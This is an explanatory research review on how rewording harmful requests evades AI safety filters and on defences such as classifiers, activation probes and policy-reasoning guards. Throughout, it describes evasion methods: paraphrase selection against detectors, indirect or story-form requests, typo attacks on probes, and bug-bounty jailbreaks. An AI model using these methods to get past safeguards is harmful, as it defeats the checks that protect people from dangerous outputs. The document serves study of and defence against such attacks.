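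A detector can appear to improve because it has learned the wrong thing. When Shill and Nandi translated machine texts into another language and back, RADAR's AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.96. But when they did the same to the human texts, the AUC fell to 0.55 and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts, so it was mostly reacting to the translation. A harm filter trained on reworded harmful examples, but no reworded harmless ones, could likewise learn to flag rewording instead of harm. HaloGuard's developers warned of the same problem with translated examples.

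Paraphrasing can lower a detector's detection rate at a strict threshold without lowering its AUC. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, guided paraphrasing left RADAR's AUC almost unchanged (0.767 before, 0.768 after) but reduced its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 12.4% to 4.4%. Harm filters often run at false positive rates below 1%.

**Gains from repeated attempts.** Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased each passage ten times and kept the version with the lowest detector score. One of OpenAI's older trained detectors caught about 92% of passages after a single paraphrase and 80% when the attacker could choose from ten. If the attempts had been independent, the detector would have caught all ten versions of only 43% of passages (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). Repeated attempts therefore helped much less than they would have if independent, as Zhou and colleagues also found for requests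 to whole models. The gain was larger against a watermark. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five successive paraphrases cut detection from 99.8% to 4.0%.

In both cases the attacker could see the detector's score. An attacker facing a harm filter usually learns only whether an attempt got through, which makes it harder to tell whether a new wording is an improvement. Keeping scores private should therefore help, but it may not be enough. Paraphrases guided by one detector also worked against others, and paraphrases guided by an open-weight guard model could similarly work against a private filter trained on similar examples.

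Longer texts help harm filters less than they help watermark detectors. A watermark leaves a little evidence in many places, so a longer text gives the detector more to work with. Harmful content can be contained in one short sentence, and giving a filter more text may just surround that sentence with harmless material.

**Matching by content.** Retrieval worked because it compared a text with specific originals, not a general style. A harm filter could similarly compare a request with known harmful requests, or an answer with the information it must not reveal. This suits the publisher, who has one secret to protect. It is harder for a general chatbot, because the provider can't list every harmful request in advance. Its filter has to recognise new harmful content as well as new wordings of old content, while Krishna and colleagues' system only had to recognise new wordings.

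DNA suppliers face a similar problem when they check orders against known sequences of concern. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI design software could change a protein's sequence enough to evade some screening tools while probably preserving its function. The sequence is comparable to wording and the function to meaning. The researchers worked with suppliers and screening developers to update the tools, which then caught an average of about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. This is an encouraging example of a filter that improved once its developers tested it on altered versions of the same threat. But the researchers predicted function by computer and didn't make the proteins, so the 97% depends on how accurate those predictions were.

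## What rewriting costs the person who uses it

Rewording a request helps the person only if the new wording still asks for the same thing and the answer is still useful, just as a redesigned protein is dangerous only if it still works. Golchin and Wetter suggest that both conditions usually hold, since most answers to their reworded requests were practical as well as unsafe. Researchers who favour the training view expect disguising requests to have greater drawbacks, at least for someone who needs many reliable answers.

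Even a good rewording can leave the user with extra work. If the mystery publisher's chatbot is asked who would be unable to come to the reunion, it might name the gardener, the victim and an aunt who has moved abroad. The reader then has to work out whose absence points to the murderer, a step that a straight answer to "Who is the murderer?" would have avoided.

### Requests that change their meaning

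Researchers measure *intent preservation* by showing a judge the original request and the reworded one and asking whether they have the same purpose. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 82% of the indirect questions kept their harmful intent, compared with over 90% of the other rewordings. These figures are approximate, because no standard test of intent preservation exists for harmful requests and the model that judged intent also judged the answers.

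An evaluation that skips this check can overstate the danger. Suppose the publisher tests 100 reworded spoiler questions and the chatbot answers 40. If rewording had turned 18 of the 100 into harmless questions such as "Is this a satisfying mystery?", and the chatbot answered all 18, it answered only 22 of the 82 real spoiler questions, a failure rate of 27% rather than 40%.

The error is worst when any answer counts as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered more of the indirect questions than of the standard requests, but fewer of its answers were harmful. Judging each answer against the original purpose avoids this error. Evaluators also need to know how many rewordings kept their purpose, and how often those led to harmful answers.

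Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the scoring method can matter. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One scoring method counted an attack as successful if an answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Another had a larger model grade how specific and convincing the answer was. These are the averages for three of the methods and for the original requests:

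| Wording of the request | No refusal phrase | Specific and convincing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 8% |
| Translated into a low-resource language | 96% | 3% |
| Repeatedly rewritten by the target model itself | 88% | 23% |
| Rewritten to be more persuasive | 62% | 53% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the methods allowed different numbers of attempts. For translation, the difference between the columns is still large. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Nearly all the specific and convincing answers in the third row came from Vicuna, an old model that also gave such answers to 24% of the original requests. The numbers for the persuasive versions fell much less between the two columns, so using a stricter judge doesn't always eliminate the danger.

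Rewording can also damage a prompt that already works. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested jailbreak prompts against the defence of the same name, which compares prompts with known jailbreaks. Of 1,440 prompts, 4.9% got harmful answers in their original form, but only 1.4% did after a model had paraphrased them to look less like known attacks. Among the prompts that got past all the filters, 71% of the originals and 42% of the paraphrases succeeded. The 42% figure is based on only 48 prompts, but it fits the paper's suggestion that paraphrasing weakened whatever made the prompts effective.

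That paraphrasing was meant to lower a similarity score. A paraphrase meant to keep the meaning can also keep the harmful purpose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a defence that rewords incoming prompts in the hope of disrupting attacks, and found that the attacks' average success rate rose from about 13% to 16%. The attacks were harmful because of what they meant, so a faithful rewording preserved the harm.

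### Answers that get worse

A judge can tell whether an answer is detailed but may not know whether it is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse school mathematics or biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked them. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's normal accuracy that it loses:

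jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax.

The drop in Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics ranged from almost nothing to about 91%, depending on the method used to get past its refusals. The largest drop came from having a second model rewrite the prompt repeatedly. A method's success at getting answers was a poor guide to their quality. Some methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the questions it would normally refuse, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

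Part of the tax may come from meaning lost in the rewriting. If the rewriting model drops a number from a mathematics problem, the strong model can solve the new problem correctly and still get the wrong answer to the original. To limit this risk, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in some tests to change only the text around the question.

Another part of their study suggests that rewording can easily cause such damage. GPT-4o reworded mathematics problems to mention alarming subjects, so that Claude would refuse them, and then reworded them again to mention unicorns or other harmless things. The researchers used only problems that the model could solve in the harmless version. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95% of the ordinary problems but only 52% of the unicorn ones. Unfamiliar subject matter may explain some of this drop, and the two sets may not have contained the same problems.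 Rewording would probably do less damage to most requests for advice, because they depend less on every detail.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the cost of two disguises on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other, which gives a tax of

(74.2 − 32.3) / 74.2 ≈ 56%

(74.2 − 49) / 74.2 ≈ 34%

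The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would get 25%. The losses are 85% and 51% of the score above that level. Both disguises were much heavier than plain rewording, so these figures don't measure how much plain rewording would lower the score.

Newer models lose less capability to such disguises. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic on five sets of biology and other science questions. The jailbreaks lowered performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. One automated attack, which left the question unchanged, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies not rely on a loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe.

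Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models, perhaps because the disguises differed. Most of the disguises Zhu and colleagues used were codes, which more capable models are better at decoding. But a more capable model can't recover part of a question that the rewriting model left out. None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to write it, so the tax may not fall in the same way for laundering.

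The jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required reasoning than on tasks that required recalling facts. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology set that needed the least reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task where Opus 4.6 had to act over several steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%.

Even a small tax can matter in a long project. Suppose a person needs ten correct answers and can't check any of them. If the model is normally right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 35%. A 7.7% tax lowers that to 16%. This supports Sharma and colleagues' argument that someone without scientific training needs unusually reliable help. Someone who can spot mistakes and ask again loses much less.

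*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that disguising text can make safety training less effective without making the model much less useful. The researchers used fixed rules to convert text into an artificial form. GPT-4.1 mini couldn't read it at first, so it got every exam question wrong but also gave no harmful answers. After seeing examples of the conversion, Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 percentage points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. The researchers deliberately made the text unlike any ordinary paraphrase, so these figures don't measure how much plain rewording reduces usefulness either.

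Providers could have a weak model reword harmless questions with known answers, then compare the strong model's accuracy on the original and reworded versions. This would safely measure how much accuracy is lost through plain rewording.

### What a rewriting model needs

A rewriting model has to accept the request and be good enough with language to reword it without losing its purpose. It probably needs little expert knowledge, but this is an inference, because the studies above didn't vary a rewriting model's expertise separately from its language skills.

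Some of the evidence points that way. The translation software that Zhou and colleagues used has no special knowledge of fraud or weapons, yet its versions usually kept the intent. But they did little to hide it, and a good disguise takes more understanding. Writing the reunion question doesn't require having read the novel, but it does require knowing that murderers tend to go to prison. An equally indirect question in a technical field might require some technical knowledge.

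General ability also seems to matter. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other models in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse. Success depended on the *capability gap* between the two models and dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

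The researchers measured the gap as the attacker's log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, minus the target's. Their median estimate across targets was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target models have the same score, the predicted success rate is about 31%. It falls to about 7% if the attacker scores 62% and the target 82%, and rises to about 73% if those scores are swapped. Some early Llama models resisted much better than predicted from their scores, probably because of heavier safety training.

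An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of the test, and less strongly with its science and engineering scores. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion and psychological insight help. This fits the idea that a rewriting model needs language skills more than expertise, but the correlation is weak evidence because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them. The attackers' task was also broader than rewording a request, since they could try many approaches and learn from the replies.

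Weak models may not match Golchin and Wetter's results, which came from a rewording model at or near the frontier. However, a rewriting model may also have to get past a separate filter, which is often smaller than the model it protects. For example, Cunningham and colleagues built the more accurate classifier in one system from Claude Haiku 4.5. A leading open-weight model could be less capable than the frontier model but more capable than its filter. It is unknown whether being more capable than the filter predicts success, because a filter trained for one job may be much better at it than its general ability suggests.

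### Removing hazardous material from training

Developers of open-weight models can't filter what people do with them after release, but they can limit what the models learn. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth. A person could also switch to an open-weight model from DeepSeek that solved 85.7%.

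Filtering the training data can remove knowledge more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The models had little knowledge of the subject, even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtering didn't weaken their other abilities. But the models could still use hazardous information when the prompt contained it.

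That exception matters for laundering because a person who wants a request reworded puts it in the prompt. If the weak model needs only to understand and rephrase the request, removing hazardous material should limit what it can do alone much more than its ability to reword. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test rewording, so this too is an inference. The same reasoning applies when a weak model assembles or clarifies a strong model's answers, since those answers supply the missing knowledge.

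Misuse uplift is measured against what the weak model achieves alone, so removal can even increase it. Suppose a person with a frontier model's help could complete 95% of the tasks in Moonshot's test. The uplift would be 4.5 percentage points over the version trained without the removal and 14 points over the released one. Removal doesn't let anyone do more harm, but it makes the frontier model's safeguards more important.

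### When open models improve

Better open-weight models should be better at rewording, and the results on the capability gap suggest that they will get past a given model's safeguards more often. But they can also do more of the harmful task themselves, so the person using them has less to gain from the frontier model.

In a simplified calculation, suppose a frontier model without safeguards could complete 90 of 100 harmful tasks. Multiplying 90 by the share of reworded requests that get through, and then by the share of accuracy that survives the jailbreak tax, gives the number of tasks a person could complete with its help. The other numbers here are also invented:

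| Open-weight model | Tasks it completes alone | Requests that get through | Jailbreak tax | Tasks completed with the frontier model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 10 | 30% | 20% | 22 | 12 points |
| Moderately behind | 35 | 70% | 10% | 57 | 22 points |
| Nearly level | 75 | 90% | 5% | 77 | 2 points |

Uplift is greatest in the middle of the table, where the open-weight model writes well but still lacks much of the frontier model's skill. Uplift is small in the last row, although the person completes the most tasks there.

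How much is left to gain depends on the field. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The difference in hacking was much larger when British and American government institutes tested the older Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps were harder, so the difference in ability was probably greater than the difference in steps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also assisted with offensive cyber tasks without objecting.

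Frontier models are also improving. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that stronger open-weight models put existing systems at greater risk, while more capable targets should be harder to jailbreak. If open-weight models stay a few months behind, each new frontier model may make some harmful tasks possible that no open-weight model can yet do alone. For those tasks, the weak model may already be good enough at language to reword requests but still have far too little expertise to do the work itself, and the uplift from getting past the safeguards would be large.

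## Defences that judge meaning instead of wording

Filters that depend on particular words become easier to get past as rewriting models improve. Developers have tried to build filters without that weakness, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most heavily tested.

### How the classifiers learn

Sharma and colleagues have a helpful-only model write prompts, and then answers to them, for each rule of their constitution. Another model removes off-topic answers and stray refusals, because a refusal labelled "harmful" would mistrain the classifier. The researchers also translate the examples, paraphrase them, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and combine these changes.

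Researchers can also add training examples from automated red-teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones. Many of the new attacks drew answers that no longer addressed the original question, and training on such attacks made the classifier worse. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer it drew shared enough content with an unrestricted model's answer to the plain question. To balance the attacks, they added a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects. When they used this material, it made up less than 2% of the training examples.

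The output filter has to judge an answer before it is complete. During training, the filter sees the first token, then the first two, and so on, and each time predicts whether the whole answer will be harmful. Early in training, every prediction counts separately. Later, training gradually switches to the highest score so far, because in use the filter stops the answer the first time a score crosses the threshold and can't take back what the user has already read. To check whether the filter stops answers soon enough, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and cut each one where the filter would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the part before the cut already contained enough to count as harmful.

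It is less clear how much the reworded examples contribute by themselves. In an experiment that used a quarter of the training data, robustness generally rose with the number of transformations, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of paraphrase or translation. Adding examples of what not to block, generated from the harmless rules, had a clearer effect and improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions lower scores can run at a lower threshold, which catches more disguised requests.

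### The 2025 results

The best-known results from 2025 come from two systems. The first was a prototype that 405 people were invited to try to break. About 183 of them took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours on it (the central estimate is 4,720). They could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got answers to ten questions about weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a strategy that got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical to deploy.

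In the most successful reports, participants used two main strategies, which were paraphrasing harmful questions into innocent-looking ones and getting very long answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that both mostly exploited the grading, which gave points for technical details whether or not they helped anyone build a weapon. When the researchers sent a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% drew a sufficiently detailed answer to the original question. The participants had evidently changed many of the questions so much that even this model no longer answered the original ones. Refusal training reduced the share to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and the two classifiers together to 0.5%.

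Sharma and colleagues also give a simple model of why partial success might not be enough. They assume that each step of a weapons project succeeds 95% of the time with full help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful participant, they suppose that an attacker gets full help on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

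For a ten-step project, the chance of completing every step is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, compared with 60% for someone with an unrestricted model. The calculation excludes retries, but a real attacker could often retry a failed step.

The second system was practical to run. It covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. It also left out the automated red-teaming data, because the harmless examples in that data were too close to the forbidden content. The system refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The test included 5,681 attempts that used transformations absent from the training data, so the classifiers had learned more than the specific transformations they were trained on. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

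The classifiers increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The system blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam and 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level one, although a filter that applied its rules correctly would have blocked almost none of either. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of the false alarms came from a limited ability to interpret the chemistry.

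Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, although the 2025 paper reports none. The paper does mention a report that at first looked like one but depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic may have meant this report or one from a different programme.

### Judging the prompt and answer together

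Separate input and output filters can miss an answer that looks harmful only when read with its prompt. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 partly solves this problem by reading the prompt and then re-evaluating the conversation as the model writes its answer.

Anthropic tested this system and its successors with paid attackers. Cunningham and colleagues counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever one strategy answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. The confidence intervals below are exact Poisson intervals calculated from their counts:

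| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Prompts | Rate per 100,000 prompts (95% interval) | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 0.036% | 28 |
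| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older, separate filters, but its two failures are too few to establish a difference. The filters received three times as many prompts, so if both systems were equally robust, 13 or more of the 15 failures would still fall on the filters about 25% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the filters' failure rate to the classifier's runs from 0.5 to 19, so the data are compatible with the classifier failing anywhere from twice as often as the filters to one-nineteenth as often.

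Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if every prompt were an independent attempt, but one person may send thousands of variations on an idea. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this made much difference.

Together, the three systems that judge the exchange as a whole failed on 8 of 993,000 prompts. By the same calculation, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favour about 4% or 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence of an improvement, but the newer systems also had newer classifiers, and the programme changed its payments and half of its questions over the same period.

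Attackers also took longer to get past the exchange classifier. Four strategies got all eight questions answered at half detail against the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

No participant found a strategy that got the staged system to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for it, which the table doesn't show. A capable rewriting model is also an automated tool, so this footnote may be a better guide to what determined attackers could do than the count of five failures.

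The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and no participant found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions at half detail. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Anthropic's re-creation of separate filters. The reduction in computing was much larger and came mostly from the system's first stage, which uses no separate language model. Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that compares it with the 0.38% that the original chemical-weapons system refused on a different sample.

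### Reading the model's own activity

That first stage is a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's *activations*. These are the numbers that the model calculates at each layer as it processes a token. If h_t is the list of activations at token t, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and b, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Because the model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small language model run as a separate filter.

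Two changes made the probe much more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't stop an answer. They also changed how training handles answers that begin harmlessly. Suppose two of the mystery chatbot's answers open with the same description of the garden, and only one goes on to name the murderer. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared description, because the answers have opposite labels. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by

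exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged raw score at token t, τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores, and the sum covers every token in the exchange. The description gets low scores and so very little weight, which leaves the probe free to call it harmless. A high score in a harmless answer gets a lot of weight, so training penalises it heavily.

The probe let through about 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. This was nearly as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to miss different attacks.

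In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly 110 times as much as the system eventually flags. Its threshold can therefore be low, and a rewording has to push a harmful exchange's score down a long way to escape notice. The second stage combines the raw scores from the probe and a Haiku-based exchange classifier:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

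A disguise that fools the classifier but not the probe may still fail, because the two scores are combined. For example, if the classifier gives a harmful exchange −1 and the probe gives it +3, the combined score is 1.2.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect probes to resist rewording. A model can't answer a question usefully without working out what it means, so the meaning should be somewhere in the model's activations however the user phrased the question. To answer the reunion question properly, the mystery chatbot has to connect the gardener, the murder and prison. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output.

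The argument shows that the information exists, but a probe still has to find it. A linear probe learns one weighted sum of activations from its training examples. If most of the spoiler questions in those examples were blunt, the weights may pick out activations that represent bluntness, even if other activations represent the murderer's identity. The probe could then give the reunion question a low score even if the chatbot understood it perfectly.

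### Probes under rewording

A study at Google DeepMind came close to testing this against a rewriting model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retell requests for help with cyberattacks as stories, and used an automated judge to check that the answers to the stories were still harmful. They compared several probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that they prompted to act as filters. The "look-alikes" are harmless security questions that resemble attacks:

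| Filter | Plain attacks missed | Attacks retold as stories missed | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 14% | 48% | 11% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 9% | 42% | 7% |
| Probe that an AI system designed | 10% | 28% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 21% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16% | 34% | 7% |

Every filter missed at least twice as many attacks when they were written as stories. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the same share of look-alikes, but the probe's miss rate rose almost fivefold while Pro's only about doubled. One would expect the opposite if reading activations were enough to detect a prompt's meaning. The probe missed only 2% of older jailbreaks that alter a prompt mechanically, so it handled strange-looking text much better than fluent rewriting.

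The stories were a new kind of input for these probes, which had been trained on ordinary attacks and conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a better design and training data from a wide range of settings, and that their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. Google nevertheless uses probes informed by this work in Gemini. The probes take little compute, and a combination that sent about 8% of prompts to a language model had a lower estimated error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

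Even typing mistakes can make a probe miss malicious prompts. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary errors to each message, such as a wrong neighbouring letter or a missing question mark. Their probe used only the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, at the end of the user's message. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. In a separate check of three models, a judge found that the models had understood 95% of the altered prompts as asking for the same thing, so the probe was less reliable than the model it monitored.

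The cause was partly mechanical. A typo changed the activations sharply at that token, but the effect had mostly disappeared about ten tokens later, so errors near the end of a message did the most damage to a probe that read only the end. David and colleagues compared several remedies:

| Probe | Caught with typos near the end | Change from clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the end of the message | 85.4% | −12.0 points |
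| Same, trained on messages with typos | 93.8% | −3.7 points |
| Same, but reads after a fixed text added to every message | 98.7% | −0.6 points |

Probes that use the whole message lost 0.5 points or less, but when typos affected every second word, they lost between 4 and 17 points, depending on how they combined the tokens. Training on altered examples recovered about 70% of the loss. This is a rare direct measurement of the benefit of such training, but it covers only typos in one small model, so the benefit from paraphrases could be quite different.

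Unfamiliar material weakened the probes more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested five types of probe on datasets left out of the training, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, even though the text was unaltered. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe that read the end of the message caught an average of 39% of malicious prompts across the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. A provider that trained its probe on typos but not on a wide enough range of subjects would leave the larger problem unsolved.

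### Restating the request first

In 2023 and 2024, researchers also proposed several defences that try to remove a request's disguise before judging it. In the simplest, a model paraphrases each incoming prompt and passes on the paraphrase. Many attacks at the time relied on strings of nonsense characters found by computer search, and paraphrasing destroys such strings.

Laundered requests contain no such string to destroy, and the attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions* became slightly more successful when a defence reworded them. The restating model can also weaken the defence by softening a request. If it turns "Who would miss the reunion?" into "Tell me about the guests", a filter that reads only the new version won't flag it. This does no harm if the chatbot also answers the new version, but if it answers the original, it is answering a request the filter never checked. The filter and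 the chatbot therefore need to receive the same text.

Back-translation defences start from the answer. The main model writes a draft, a second model guesses what question the draft answers, and the system checks whether the main model would refuse that question. If the draft says that the gardener is in prison for murder, a natural guess is "What happened to the murderer?", which is much plainer than the reunion question. The method can uncover a purpose that the original wording hid, but only if the draft reveals it. An answer such as "everyone except the man with the roses" would give the second model too little information to identify that purpose.

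Sharma and colleagues used a related step when grading attacks. A model read the prompt, worked out how the answer might be disguised and wrote instructions for undoing the disguise. A model then followed those instructions to rewrite the answer in plain English. Like an exchange classifier, this method uses both the prompt and the answer, but it decodes the answer before it is judged. It requires several calls to a language model, which is practical for grading but would be expensive for every message to a chatbot.

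Voting defences create several versions of a prompt and combine the verdicts. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and the provider blocks a request if the filter flags any of five rewordings. If the errors are independent, the false positive rate becomes

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The share of harmless requests blocked would stay at 0.1% if the filter always gave all five rewordings the same verdict, and it can't exceed 0.5%. The provider would therefore block between 1,000 and 5,000 of every million harmless requests.

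The benefit also depends on how independent the errors are. Say the filter misses 30% of harmful requests in any one wording:

| Rule | Harmless requests blocked, if errors are independent | Harmful requests missed, if errors are independent | Both rates, if all wordings get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 0.1% | 30% | 0.1% and 30% |
| Block if any of five is flagged | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% and 30% |
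| Block if at least three of five are flagged | Almost 0% | 16% | 0.1% and 30% |

If ten in a million requests were harmful, blocking a request whenever any of its wordings was flagged would catch at most about three more of them and raise up to 4,000 more false alarms. A provider might accept that many false alarms in a filter for weapons but not in one for spoilers. It could keep the total false positive rate at 0.1% by raising the threshold until the rate for each wording was about 0.02%, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests in each wording.

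A majority vote lets the provider lower the filter's threshold instead. If errors on different wordings were independent, the filter could flag nearly 5% of harmless requests in each wording, and the majority rule would still block only 0.1%. The lower threshold would also miss far fewer harmful requests. Real errors are correlated, because a harmless question about poisons still mentions poisons after rewording, so the provider would have to measure how low the threshold could go.

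Either rule requires running the filter at least five times and using a model to write the versions. Pinneri and Louizos instead trained a guard to score paraphrases consistently, which aimed for similar stability without the extra computation at run time. A provider could also use the vote only for requests that a less compute-intensive first stage flags as suspicious.

### Guards that reason from a written policy

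Most of the guard models in earlier sections learned fixed categories of harm. In 2025 and 2026, developers also built guards that receive a plain-language policy along with the text and may reason before giving a verdict. One of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, barely changed its verdicts when researchers added misleading sentences.

Reasoning is well suited to catching indirect requests. The publisher's policy might forbid any question whose honest answer would identify the murderer. A guard that reasons could consider why a character would miss the reunion, identify death and prison as possible reasons, and conclude that the answer would give away the ending. A guard that gives an immediate verdict has to recognise the problem without these steps. The publisher could also change the policy by editing a sentence instead of retraining the guard.

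However, a guard that receives a policy doesn't necessarily use it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting, shuffling or swapping rules on subjects such as data protection and healthcare. Accuracy stayed about the same for every guard and probe in the study. Some of the guards, including Llama Guard 3, have no way to receive a custom rule, so their result is unsurprising. But one guard that does receive the rule correctly identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, and still barely changed its verdict when that clause was replaced with one permitting the conduct.

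Sadhu and colleagues call this *rule blindness*. They suggest the detectors respond to a general impression of wrongdoing in the text. Many public tests can't reveal the problem because the label can be guessed from the description of each case alone. On four of the seven compliance benchmarks they examined closely, a simple word-counting model that never saw the rule did so well that the benchmark couldn't show whether a detector had used the rule.

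They therefore built a test that pairs two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the right verdict by itself. The publisher could do the same with two policies, one that protects the murderer's identity and one that protects the name of the heir:

| | Policy protects the murderer | Policy protects the heir |
|---|---|---|
| "Who would miss the reunion?" | Block | Allow |
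| "Who moves into the house?" | Allow | Block |

A guard that reacts to the question alone can get only half of these right. In the real test, none of the fast detectors reliably combined the rule with the scenario, but step-by-step reasoning avoided this failure. The study covers regulations rather than weapons or hacking, and it did not test rewording. It still matters for laundering, because blander wording should fool a guard that relies on a general impression of wrongdoing.

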